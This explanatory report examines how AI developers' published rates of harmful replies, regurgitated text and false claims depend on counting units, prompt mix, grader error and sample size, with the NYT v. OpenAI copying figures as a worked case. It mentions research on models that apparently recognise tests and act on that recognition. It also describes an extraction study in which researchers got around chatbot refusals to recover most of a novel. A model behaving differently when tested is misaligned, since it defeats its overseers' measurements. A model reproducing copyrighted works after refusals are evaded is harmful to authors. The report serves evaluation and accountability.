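# Auditing the rates of harmful, copied and false outputs that AI developers report

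## What a reported rate is made of

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish figures for how often those models give harmful advice, make false statements, copy text from newspapers and books, or refuse harmless requests. They also publish figures for misconduct by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. A reported rate is the published share of outputs, conversations or users in which someone found a stated problem. Usually the developer designs the test, runs it and publishes the result. The percentage means little unless the reader knows what the developer counted, how many outputs, conversations or users were checked, which requests the model received, and who judged the results.

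Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, contains a typical example. Anthropic sent the model requests that were harmful or clearly broke its usage policy, and measured how often the reply did not facilitate the harm. The rate was 94.67% through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to send requests, with no system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). It was 99.53% on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The same model therefore gave a harmful reply to 5.33% of requests in the first setting and 0.47% in the second, an elevenfold difference.

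Developers report tests of a model at release in a system card, which some call a model card. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page where the company posts scores between releases, describes the cards as a record of safety metrics at launch. The developer writes the card and runs most of the tests. Anthropic ran the majority of the Fable 5.1 evaluations in-house and brought in outside testers for some of the rest. The developer may also be able to edit what outside testers write for the card. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, drafted a summary of its own tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 card. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the model's scores on a health benchmark on September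 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

Seven choices lie behind a figure like Anthropic's 94.67%.

| Part | What it settles | In the 94.67% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Event counted | What must happen for an output to count | The reply did not facilitate the requested harm |
| Unit of counting | What the denominator counts | Prompts |
| Prompt distribution | The mix of requests | Harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages |
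| Grader | The person or program that decides | Anthropic's own grading, deliberately conservative |
| Model configuration | Instructions, settings and filters around the model | API, no system prompt, no production safeguards |
| Number of attempts | How many tries each request gets | A single exchange |
| Period | The dates and the model version | Final version, before release in September 2026 |

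A rate can count more than its name suggests. Anthropic graded strictly so that more kinds of failure would show up, and many of the replies it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer, which a drug-service worker might call a good answer. When a grader gives a score instead of a yes or no, someone also has to choose a cut-off. Anthropic published a figure of 43% for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that this is the share of test transcripts that an AI judge scored 6 or higher out of 10 for signs that the model believed it was being tested and acted on that belief. Transcripts with weaker signs, scored 2 to 5, did not count. A cut-off of 5 or 7 could give a different percentage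 for the same transcripts.

Configuration includes more than the system prompt. Both columns of the Fable 5.1 table leave out the real-time filters and monitoring that Anthropic runs in production, and OpenAI runs its main safety benchmark without system-level safeguards, so these scores describe the model more than the product people use. The number of attempts matters because a persistent user can try many times. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues calculate in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that a request that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. The test period matters because a model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it scored at launch.

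### Replies, conversations and users

Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is bad, that a conversation has eight replies, and that a user has ten conversations a week. If each reply goes bad independently of the others, the chance that a run of k replies contains at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − r)^k

where r is the rate per reply. For a conversation k is 8, and the result is 0.8%. For a user's week k is 80, and the result is about 7.7%. A developer could truthfully publish 0.1%, 0.8% or 7.7% for the same behavior.

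Real failures tend to cluster, which lowers the rates for conversations and for weeks. Suppose 1,000 conversations contain 8,000 replies, eight of them bad. If the bad replies are scattered at random, they spoil about eight conversations. If a conversation that goes wrong tends to stay wrong, so that bad replies come four at a time, they spoil only two. The conversation rate drops from 0.8% to 0.2% while the reply rate stays at 0.1%. Clustering lowers the weekly rate in the same way, since some users repeatedly return to risky subjects. From the reply rate alone, we can tell only that the weekly rate is between 0.1%, if a few users get nothing but bad replies, and 8%, if no user ever gets two in a week.

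Safeguard triggers can be strongly clustered among organizations. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* reports that one Anthropic safeguard triggered in 0.03% of queries and for 0.1% of organizations. If triggers were independent, those two rates would be consistent only if the typical organization had sent about three queries. Organizations that use an AI service surely send more than that, so most of the triggers must have come from a small group of them.

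When the unit changes along with other parts of the rate, one rate can't be converted into the other. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported harmless replies to 100% of single harmful requests about child safety sent through the API, but appropriate behavior throughout in 86% of longer conversations. The gap arises partly from length and partly because, in the longer tests, a second model plays a user who tries to steer the conversation step by step toward harm, and the grader uses a rubric specific to the subject.

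### The mix of prompts

A model's overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = sum, over all types of prompt, of (share of prompts × rate for that type)

Suppose 99.9% of prompts are ordinary and lead to a bad output 0.01% of the time, while the other 0.1% are risky and lead to one 20% of the time. Ordinary prompts then contribute about 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate and risky prompts 0.02, for a total of about 0.03%. On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and risky prompts, the same model would have a rate of about 10%, more than 300 times as high.

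Both numbers are correct. The 10% is more useful to an engineer who wants to find weak spots or compare two models, because a test with a 0.03% failure rate would need a very large number of prompts to produce a handful of failures. But the 10% is nearly useless for estimating how often the model fails in production traffic, the requests that real users send, unless the reader also knows what share of that traffic each kind of prompt makes up. Only someone with access to the traffic can measure those shares, and the overall rate is sensitive to them. Two-thirds of the bad replies in the example come from one prompt in a thousand, so if risky prompts made up 0.2% of traffic instead of 0.1%, the overall rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.05%.

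OpenAI built its main safety benchmark for GPT-6 Astra around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Choosing prompts this way also biases comparisons in favor of newer models. If a developer collects requests that an older model handled badly, that model will score poorly on them, and a new model would show some lead even if it were no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges this effect for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. Attacker programs wrote those prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models, and OpenAI says those models' lower scores are expected.

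### Errors by the grader

Somebody or something has to decide whether each output is bad. At the scale of thousands of replies that is often another AI model; OpenAI's name for its tool is an autograder. Two numbers describe how good a grader is. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly bad outputs that it flags. Specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it lets pass. If p is the true rate, then

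observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for screening tests, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains. When bad replies are rare, even a small false positive rate can push the observed rate far above the true one. Suppose p is 0.1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are bad, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable ones. That makes 1,089 flags, an observed rate of about 1.1%, which is eleven times the true rate. Only about one in twelve flagged replies is bad.

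In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published the correction, which is the same equation solved for p:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 1.089%, the formula gives 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders and uses a calibration set to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

The correction has limits, most of which affect rare events. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the grader flags bad and acceptable outputs at the same rate, so its flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows. Near that point, the estimate becomes unstable and its margin of error can grow sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The formula also returns a negative rate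 when the observed rate is lower than the grader's false-positive rate (1 minus specificity), according to *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024).

Even with a good grader, the corrected rate can be far off. In the worked example, 999 of the 1,089 flags are false, so an accurate correction depends almost entirely on knowing the specificity precisely. If the developer tests the grader on 1,000 replies that people have judged acceptable and it wrongly flags ten, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected value of p could then be anywhere from zero to about 0.6%, when the true value is 0.1%. To narrow that range, the developer needs far more labeled replies, or people to read the flagged replies and discard the false alarms.

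The formula also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on everything it grades. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used 164 labeled pairs of review comments to correct a count over 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs compared two human reviewers, but none of the labeled pairs did, and the study calls the transfer of error rates to human-human pairs "a plausible but untested assumption". Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of how differing error rates can mislead. Two AI systems each misbehave in half of cases, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Its errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, so the observed rates are 60% and 46%, and the second system would look clearly safer.

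Low sensitivity lowers the observed rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the defect patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. On one batch the judge flagged nothing. The correction doesn't help there, because with an observed rate of zero it returns zero or a negative number, whatever the sensitivity. The paper also cautions against mixing units in the formula, since its one-in-five figure counts defect patterns and the flagged rate counts single turns of a conversation.

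### Sampling error and the wrong measurement

Even a perfect grader sees only a sample. If the sampled outputs are independent, the number of bad ones follows the binomial distribution, the same one that governs repeated coin tosses. The textbook 95% confidence interval is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

where n is the number of outputs. Intervals built by a sound 95% method contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The textbook formula works well enough for common events and badly for rare ones. With three bad replies in 10,000 it gives a lower limit below zero. An exact calculation gives a range from 0.006% to 0.09%, so the true rate could be nearly three times the observed 0.03%, or a fifth of it.

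When a test finds no bad replies, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong because the true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n independent trials would have a 5% chance of producing no bad replies. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no bad replies in 1,000 trials, the upper bound is about 0.3%, and with none in 10,000 it is about 0.03%.

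Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives the rate at which the model refused harmless requests through the API as 0%, with no margin of error, though nearly every other entry in the table has one. Margins elsewhere in the card suggest the scale of testing. If they are ordinary 95% margins, the ±0.73 points on the 94.67% score would correspond to about 3,600 replies, and the ±0.08 points on the 99.53% score to about 28,000. Zero refusals in 3,600 replies would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.08%, and zero in 28,000 with a rate of up to 0.01%.

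The rule of three also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader catches only a share s of bad outputs, the bound becomes 3/(n × s), so a grader with 20% sensitivity raises it fivefold, to 15/n. If s is unknown, there is no bound, which is why *Catching One in Five* treats a near-zero flagged rate as uninformative about the true rate.

Outputs may also not be independent. Ten runs of one prompt, or one prompt in seven languages, contain less information than the same number of unrelated prompts, so an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow. Bronder (2026) acknowledges in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* that his own intervals have this problem, because he ran each test scenario several times. The study of AI reviewers dealt with it by resampling whole papers 10,000 times, which kept all the pairs from one paper together.

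None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the test measures something other than what its name suggests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 98.51% (±0.14 points) for Claude Fable 5 on claude.ai. In September it reported 99.54% (±0.07) for the same model and attributed such differences to routine evaluation updates. The rate of harmful replies fell by about two-thirds between the two cards, and the change in percentage points was seven times the larger margin. Testing more prompts would have narrowed both intervals but would not have closed the gap between them.

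Some of the prompts used to measure a rate can be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts that other researchers had used to test models from several companies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable to answer. A high failure rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe, even if the rate is based on many replies.

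Bronder tested how a test's design affects the reported rate by keeping the model fixed and changing the test. He had a language model play a text adventure in which it had to declare its quest complete or unreachable, and it made one of those claims in 38 of 40 games. When he allowed a third answer, "incomplete", and replayed the same four scenarios, the number fell to 7 in 40. In a separate comparison, he added one sentence explaining how to win, and false verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. Bronder does not claim that effects of this size would appear elsewhere, since he used one combination of models in one invented world. Still, someone who had seen only the first 40 games could have reported a 95% rate of overconfident claims, with a reasonably narrow confidence interval, when most of that rate came from the missing third answer.

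## Copied text: 24 passages in 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It accused them of copying millions of its articles to train AI models and alleged that ChatGPT sometimes repeated those articles to users. Other news publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York now handles all the cases together. On September 4, 2026, all sides asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling on some or all of a case without a trial.

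OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports a copying rate of 0.00012%, or about one conversation in 830,000. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation, or output that repeats training text word for word. OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly small rates: 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group of papers, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis (the owner of CNET and PCMag), 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words. All of these numbers come from OpenAI's account of the evidence, in a brief its lawyers wrote to win the motion.

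The rate matters because OpenAI relies on fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including whether the copying harms the market for the original. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't compete with the articles as a source of their text if it almost never shows that text.

OpenAI describes the publishers' results as "ranging from 0.000002% to 0.00011%", but these are probably rates for different works rather than rival estimates of one quantity. If each expert searched only for articles from the publisher that hired them, the rates should be added up, which gives 0.00014%, slightly above OpenAI's own figure. The experts also can't all have used the same logs. The Intercept's 0.000002% would be 0.4 of a passage in 20 million conversations, so its expert must have searched a larger set. Elsewhere in the brief, OpenAI says the two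 sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged copies in 108 million conversations, a rate of 0.00006%. OpenAI's expert judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 cases.

### The publishers' answer

The publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs, dispute the sample itself. In July 2026 they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the sample and left redactions that hampered their searches. They also want the court to find, as a sanction, that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work, or would have contained it if OpenAI had produced them properly. If the court agreed, OpenAI could no longer base an argument on the 24 passages.

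In their September brief, the publishers press their claims about what ChatGPT outputs only against Microsoft, according to PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry. They think those claims against OpenAI are not ready to be decided until the court rules on sanctions. For now, their case against OpenAI focuses on how the company acquired the articles and trained on them.

That part of their case doesn't need a high rate of regurgitation. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times argues that the companies copied its works at scale to build commercial substitutes. A close summary can be a substitute without repeating a single sentence, because it may satisfy a reader who would otherwise have opened the article. A search for verbatim text won't find such a summary. OpenAI replies that nobody owns facts, and that Judge Stein has already rejected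 the claim that its models infringe by summarizing the facts in the publishers' articles.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on November 2 that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment. OpenAI had repeated the 24-in-20-million figure on October 23, when it opposed the publishers' motion, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (PayAuthors, 2026), a summary on a site that tracks AI copyright cases. *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI's running list of filings, records that on October 6 the court granted the company's motion to strike a study that the plaintiffs had cited. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded the study without disclosing it and that the plaintiffs withdrew it.

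### Recalculating the rate

If all 24 passages were correctly identified as copies, an exact 95% interval for the count runs from about 15 to 36, which puts the rate between 0.00008% and 0.00018%. This uncertainty from chance is small compared with the ones that follow. The interval also assumes that the sample is random and that the search caught every copy. If it caught only half, the true rate would be twice as high. The publishers' experts found similar rates, but if they searched the same redacted logs by similar methods, they may have missed the same copies.

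Even a tiny rate of copying produces a fair number of copies at ChatGPT's level of traffic. National Law Review describes the sample as 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which would put the full set at 4 billion conversations and about 4,800 copied passages (interval 3,100 to 7,100). But the same article says that OpenAI has preserved tens of billions of logs, and 20 billion would raise the estimate to 24,000 passages. Neither estimate includes conversations that OpenAI has deleted.

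The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per conversation or per output. On the same day, OpenAI filed a companion brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case brought by the Authors Guild and a group of novelists. The brief says that OpenAI's expert searched 95 million outputs from the same 20 million conversations and found 14 passages from the authors' 212 books, a rate of 0.00007%. That figure is correct only as a rate per conversation. The rate per output is 0.000015%, which is more favorable to OpenAI. Counted per output, the 24 news passages would come to 0.000025%, or one in about four million.

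Most ChatGPT users aren't asking about the news, let alone about the articles in this case. According to OpenAI, more than 95% of the Times articles at issue appeared before November 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. A request for help with a spreadsheet wouldn't lead the model to recite one of them, but the conversation still counts in the denominator. Measuring how often ChatGPT copies the publishers' work when that work is the subject would require dividing by only the conversations about it.

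Nobody has published that number, but OpenAI has given an upper limit. In November 2025, while fighting an order to hand over the logs, OpenAI (2025) told the court that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were unrelated to the publishers' claims, which leaves fewer than 2,000. If all 24 passages came from those conversations, the rate is above 1.2%, more than 10,000 times the published rate. OpenAI attributed the estimate to the publishers, who had written that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were likely to be responsive to their requests for evidence. That would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations, and the rate would be between 2% and 12%.

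| What the 24 passages are divided by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs in the sample | 95 million | 0.000025% |
| All conversations in the sample | 20 million | 0.00012% |
| Conversations related to the claims, by OpenAI's statement | Under 2,000 | Above 1.2% |
| Responsive conversations, by the publishers' high estimate | 1,200 | 2% |
| Responsive conversations, by the publishers' low estimate | 200 | 12% |

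The rates in the last three rows are much less certain than the 0.00012% because they rest on an estimate that the publishers' lawyers made before any analysis of the sample. The publishers also had a reason to guess low. They gave the estimate in a motion for a sample of 120 million conversations, and the argument for a large sample was stronger if relevant conversations were rare. If 1% of the 20 million conversations turned out to concern the publishers' work, the rate would be 24 in 200,000, or 0.012%. Anyone who holds the logs could replace the estimate with a count by searching for the publishers' names, headlines and web addresses and reading a sample of the hits.

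### How many words make a copy

A count of copied passages also depends on how many consecutive words qualify as a copy. In its brief against the publishers, OpenAI counts "verbatim" passages and states no minimum length. In its brief against the authors, it counts "verbatim or near-verbatim" passages. Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. With a 50-word minimum, only those two would have counted, and the rate would have fallen to 0.00001%.

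OpenAI also states that none of the 14 passages represented more than 0.017% of a book. For the longest passage, this looks like an error. That passage has 122 words, which would be 0.017% of a book of about 720,000 words. By the brief's own numbers, *A Game of Thrones*, a very long novel, has about 306,000. A misplaced decimal point would explain the figure, since 122 words are 0.17% of a 72,000-word novel, which is an ordinary length. The corrected share would still be tiny, so the error, if it is one, does little damage to OpenAI's argument. But it suggests that nobody checked the percentage against the word count before filing.

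Searches that require long runs of matching words miss copies with small changes. If a reply reproduces a 59-word passage from an article but changes the thirtieth word, it contains two unbroken runs of 29 words. A search for runs of 30 would find nothing, though any reader would call the passage a copy. Searches for shorter runs catch such copies but also find many other matches. A politician's statement, the full name of a court case or a standard disclaimer can be 16 words long and appear in hundreds of articles. If ChatGPT quotes the statement, the words match the Times' text but may not have come from the Times.

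Two reasonable counts of copied text can be far apart. Suppose a company searches the logs of 10 million chatbot conversations. It finds 20 replies that match one of a few hundred novels for 30 words or more, and 50,000 replies that share at least 16 words with a news article. Divided by the 10 million conversations, the first count gives a rate of 0.0002% and the second gives 0.5%, which is 2,500 times as high.

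The gap can't all be attributed to the threshold, because the works differ too. One search covered a few hundred books, and the other covered news archives with millions of articles. The more text a search compares replies with, the more matches it will find. If the chatbot can search the web, some of the shared words may come from a page it had just retrieved rather than from text the model memorized in training. And if the company had picked the 10 million conversations by keyword, neither percentage would be a rate for its users in general. The selection would probably raise the share of conversations with copied text, and it could miss copies in conversations without a keyword. Isolating the effect of the threshold would require running the 16-word and 30-word searches on the same logs for the same works.

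In the New York case, the publishers instead use a 16-word match to prove that an article was in the training data. According to PPC Land, the Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on articles that pass two tests. At least 80% of the article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. The publishers remove quoted material before comparing the texts. These precautions exclude most of the accidental matches that a 16-word test alone would allow.

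In 2021, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, told users that about 0.1% of suggestions from its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, might contain code copied word for word from the training data. Albert Ziegler described the underlying study in *Research recitation* (2021). He examined 453,780 Python suggestions that the assistant had made to about 300 GitHub employees in their daily work. An automatic filter for long overlaps with the training data flagged 473 of them (0.10%). Ziegler reviewed these by hand and set aside near-duplicates of other cases, along with stock material, such as lists of common names, that programmers everywhere write in much the same way. He considered the remaining 41 cases, or 0.009% of suggestions, to be real recitation.

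He also reported this result as one case for every ten weeks that a person used the tool. All three figures describe the same suggestions. The 0.1% figure includes material that few people would call copying, and the 0.009% figure depends on one employee's judgment of what to exclude. A programmer worried about accidentally violating someone's license would probably learn most from the rate of one case per ten weeks.

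### What happens when someone tries

Language models learn by predicting the next word. A passage that occurs hundreds of times in the training data can become so predictable that the model continues it word for word. OpenAI says that it removes duplicates from its training data for this reason and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also describes a filter that checks ChatGPT's replies, as the model writes them, against a list of sequences that were prone to regurgitation in internal tests. The 24 copied passages in the logs therefore got past these safeguards, mostly in conversations with people who weren't trying to get around them.

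The briefs also describe tests in which experts wrote the prompts. In one, OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly selected articles and collected more than 68,000 outputs, none of which contained regurgitated text. The test was far too small to confirm the rate found in the logs. Even if the outputs had been independent, finding no copies in 68,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.0044% by the rule of three, about 37 times the rate in the logs. The outputs weren't independent, since there were about 96 for each article.

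Counted by article, the same test gives an upper bound of 0.42% (3 divided by 710). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, so the test doesn't rule out that prompts like these could produce copied text from as many as 45,000 of them. According to PPC Land, OpenAI contends that the publishers' own expert evidence shows only 6.3 million of the works were in the training data. If so, about 300 of the 710 articles tested were not in that data, and the models could not have reproduced them from memory.

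In the second test, the expert used what OpenAI calls adversarial prompting, meaning prompts intended to make the model regurgitate text. He sent more than 9,400 prompts about 19 articles, one from each of 19 news outlets, and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. The average would be the same if the model had reproduced 2.3% of every article, or 44% of one article and none of the other 18, a difference that would matter to a newspaper.

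OpenAI says the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to get copied text, including on GPT models that the public can't use and with settings available only through the API. They got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works they tested for, and recovered on average less than 4.4% of each of those works. OpenAI compares this with the Google Books lawsuit, where the plaintiffs' experts extracted 16% of a book from Google's search tool and the appeals court still found fair use.

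The Times alone asserts claims over about 6 million articles. If the 2.6% ceiling applied to them, a determined person could extract at least a fragment from up to about 157,000 articles. For a typical article of 800 words, 4.4% is about 35 words. OpenAI can truthfully describe this result as a few dozen words from a small minority of articles, and the publishers can truthfully describe it as copied text from more than 100,000 works.

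The authors' expert ran a similar experiment on the novels, with more than 5.3 million prompts. Most contained a passage from a book and an instruction to continue it verbatim. The longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, which OpenAI says is 0.62% of the book. This figure covers only the longest single run, so it measures something different from the 4.4% for news articles. A model could reproduce half a novel in thousand-word pieces and still do well by this measure.

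### Whole books from commercial chatbots

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Stanford researchers Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured the total instead, and for some models they found much more. They tested four models sold commercially in 2025. They gave each model a short piece from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more until it refused or stopped producing the book. Two of the models complied with the opening request as written, but for the other two the researchers first had to get around refusals. They then counted how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly verbatim blocks. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

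| Model | Share of the book recovered | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | $2.40 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | $8 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | $1.40 |

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed more than a plain request. Claude then produced nearly all of the book. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts to get started and eventually refused to continue. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a fair ranking. A different approach might have recovered more from GPT-4.1, and companies have since replaced all four models with newer ones. Still, GPT-4.1's low figure is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it trains its models to refuse such requests.

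*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. It is among the most quoted and most pirated books on the internet, and models memorize text that is repeated in their training data. In an earlier study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used models whose parameters are public, so they could calculate the probability that a model would continue a given passage exactly. For 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce passages of 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at least half the time. But even the largest models had memorized little of most books in the study. A test on 19 or even 710 random newspaper articles could therefore easily miss the few texts that a model has memorized, and results for *Harry Potter* are weak evidence about an ordinary article from 1974.

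A chatbot that can recite a novel can still have a copying rate of 0.00012%. Suppose a model gave a full copy of a famous book to everyone who asked persistently enough, and one conversation in 10 million was such an attempt. A sample of 20 million conversations would then contain about two such copies. The expert who searched the logs would report 0.00001%, and the expert who wrote the prompts would report 100%. The log search measures how often users receive copied text, while extraction tests measure whether the model can produce it and how much effort that takes.

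Whether the logs or deliberate extraction attempts matter more depends on the harm. The logs are better evidence of lost readers and sales, provided the sample is sound, because those losses depend on how much copied text people get. OpenAI is right that a publisher's expert with 250 million prompts does not behave like a subscriber looking for an article. But log searches can't show whether the model contains a recoverable copy of the work, and past traffic is a poor guide to how much people will copy once an extraction method becomes widely known. If extracting a book costs a few dollars, the rate of copying could rise quickly without any change to the model. Safeguards could also lower it while leaving the memorized text in place.

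### Copying that nobody asked for

Extraction tests use prompts that ask for a copy, and the searches in the lawsuits cover only works that the plaintiffs own. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots harmless tasks closer to everyday use, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, and compared the replies with a large collection of text from the web. They counted any stretch of at least 50 characters that appeared in both as reproduced. For some types of task, such stretches made up as much as 15% of the models' text, and in the worst cases an entire reply already existed online. Texts that people wrote for the same tasks overlapped with the web far less.

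The 15% is more than 100,000 times OpenAI's 0.00012%, but the two measurements differ in almost every way. Fifty characters are eight to ten words, so many of the matches must be common phrases that nobody owns. The 15% comes from a comparison with the web at large, whereas OpenAI's expert searched for text from a fixed list of news articles. The 15% is also a share of the text, while OpenAI counted passages per conversation. A reply in which one sentence in seven matches something online would count toward the first figure but add nothing to the second, unless the sentence came from one of the plaintiffs' articles.

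This kind of overlap is harmless in most replies, and a person who asks for a cover letter may well want the standard phrases. The rare reply that is mostly or entirely copied is a problem because the user has no reason to suspect it, whereas someone who gives a chatbot the first page of a novel expects copied text back. Aerni and colleagues also tested prompts that discouraged copying. These lowered the average overlap, but some replies still contained long copied passages.

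## How news publishers obtained ChatGPT's logs, and why they dispute the sample

OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug" in a blog post on January 8, 2024, twelve days after the New York Times sued. Nobody outside the company could check this, because OpenAI held the records of ChatGPT's conversations with users. The 0.00012% copying rate could be calculated because the publishers spent the next two years getting some of those records through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

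The publishers first asked for chat logs in May 2024. OpenAI answered that it couldn't readily search them. It compresses conversations before moving them to long-term storage, and after that only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. In an appeal brief, OpenAI (2025) said that finding every mention of the Times would mean decompressing billions of conversations. The two sides negotiated over a sample instead. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and 120 million in July, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August they picked the conversations from a list OpenAI supplied. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

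A larger sample would have reduced the error from chance. When a search finds k copies, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the measured rate. With 24 copies in 20 million conversations, the margin is about 40%. At the same rate, 120 million conversations would contain about 144 copies (a margin of 16%) and 1.4 billion about 1,680 (5%). The Decoder reported that OpenAI's expert, the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, considered 20 million statistically valid, while the Times wanted enough data to show trends over time. He was right about the overall rate, because copying would still be very rare if the estimate were off by 40%. But 24 copies over 24 months average one a month, which is too few to tell whether the rate was rising or falling.

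### Who would search the logs

In October 2025 the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI offered to find and hand over only the relevant conversations. The two sides would agree on search terms and look for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles. For everything else, they would use classifiers, programs that sort conversations by topic, so nobody had to read them.

OpenAI's main argument was privacy. It was removing names, contact details and identifying numbers from the logs, but told the court that private details such as medical information, finances and confidential source code would remain (OpenAI, 2025). Removing names also doesn't always prevent people from being identified. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users under anonymous labels, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also pointed out that the Times had successfully resisted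 handing over 82,150 of its own AI chat logs by citing the same kinds of private information. In a letter, the publishers called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce all 20 million conversations. She refused OpenAI's request to reconsider, reasoning that conversations with copied text were relevant to the publishers' claims and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defense, which relies partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. Judge Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found she had properly weighed users' privacy against three protections: the limit of 20 million conversations, the removal of identifying details, and a court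 order restricting who could see the logs. OpenAI had relied on a ruling about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein considered the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

Access to the full sample matters because a search doesn't show the copies it missed. Under OpenAI's proposal, the publishers could have checked the matching conversations for false alarms but would have had no good way to find missed copies. Even if the search had missed as many copies as it found, someone reading unmatched conversations at random would have had to go through about 800,000 to come across one. With the full logs, an expert can search again for shorter strings of words, or allow for small changes, and see how many more copies appear.

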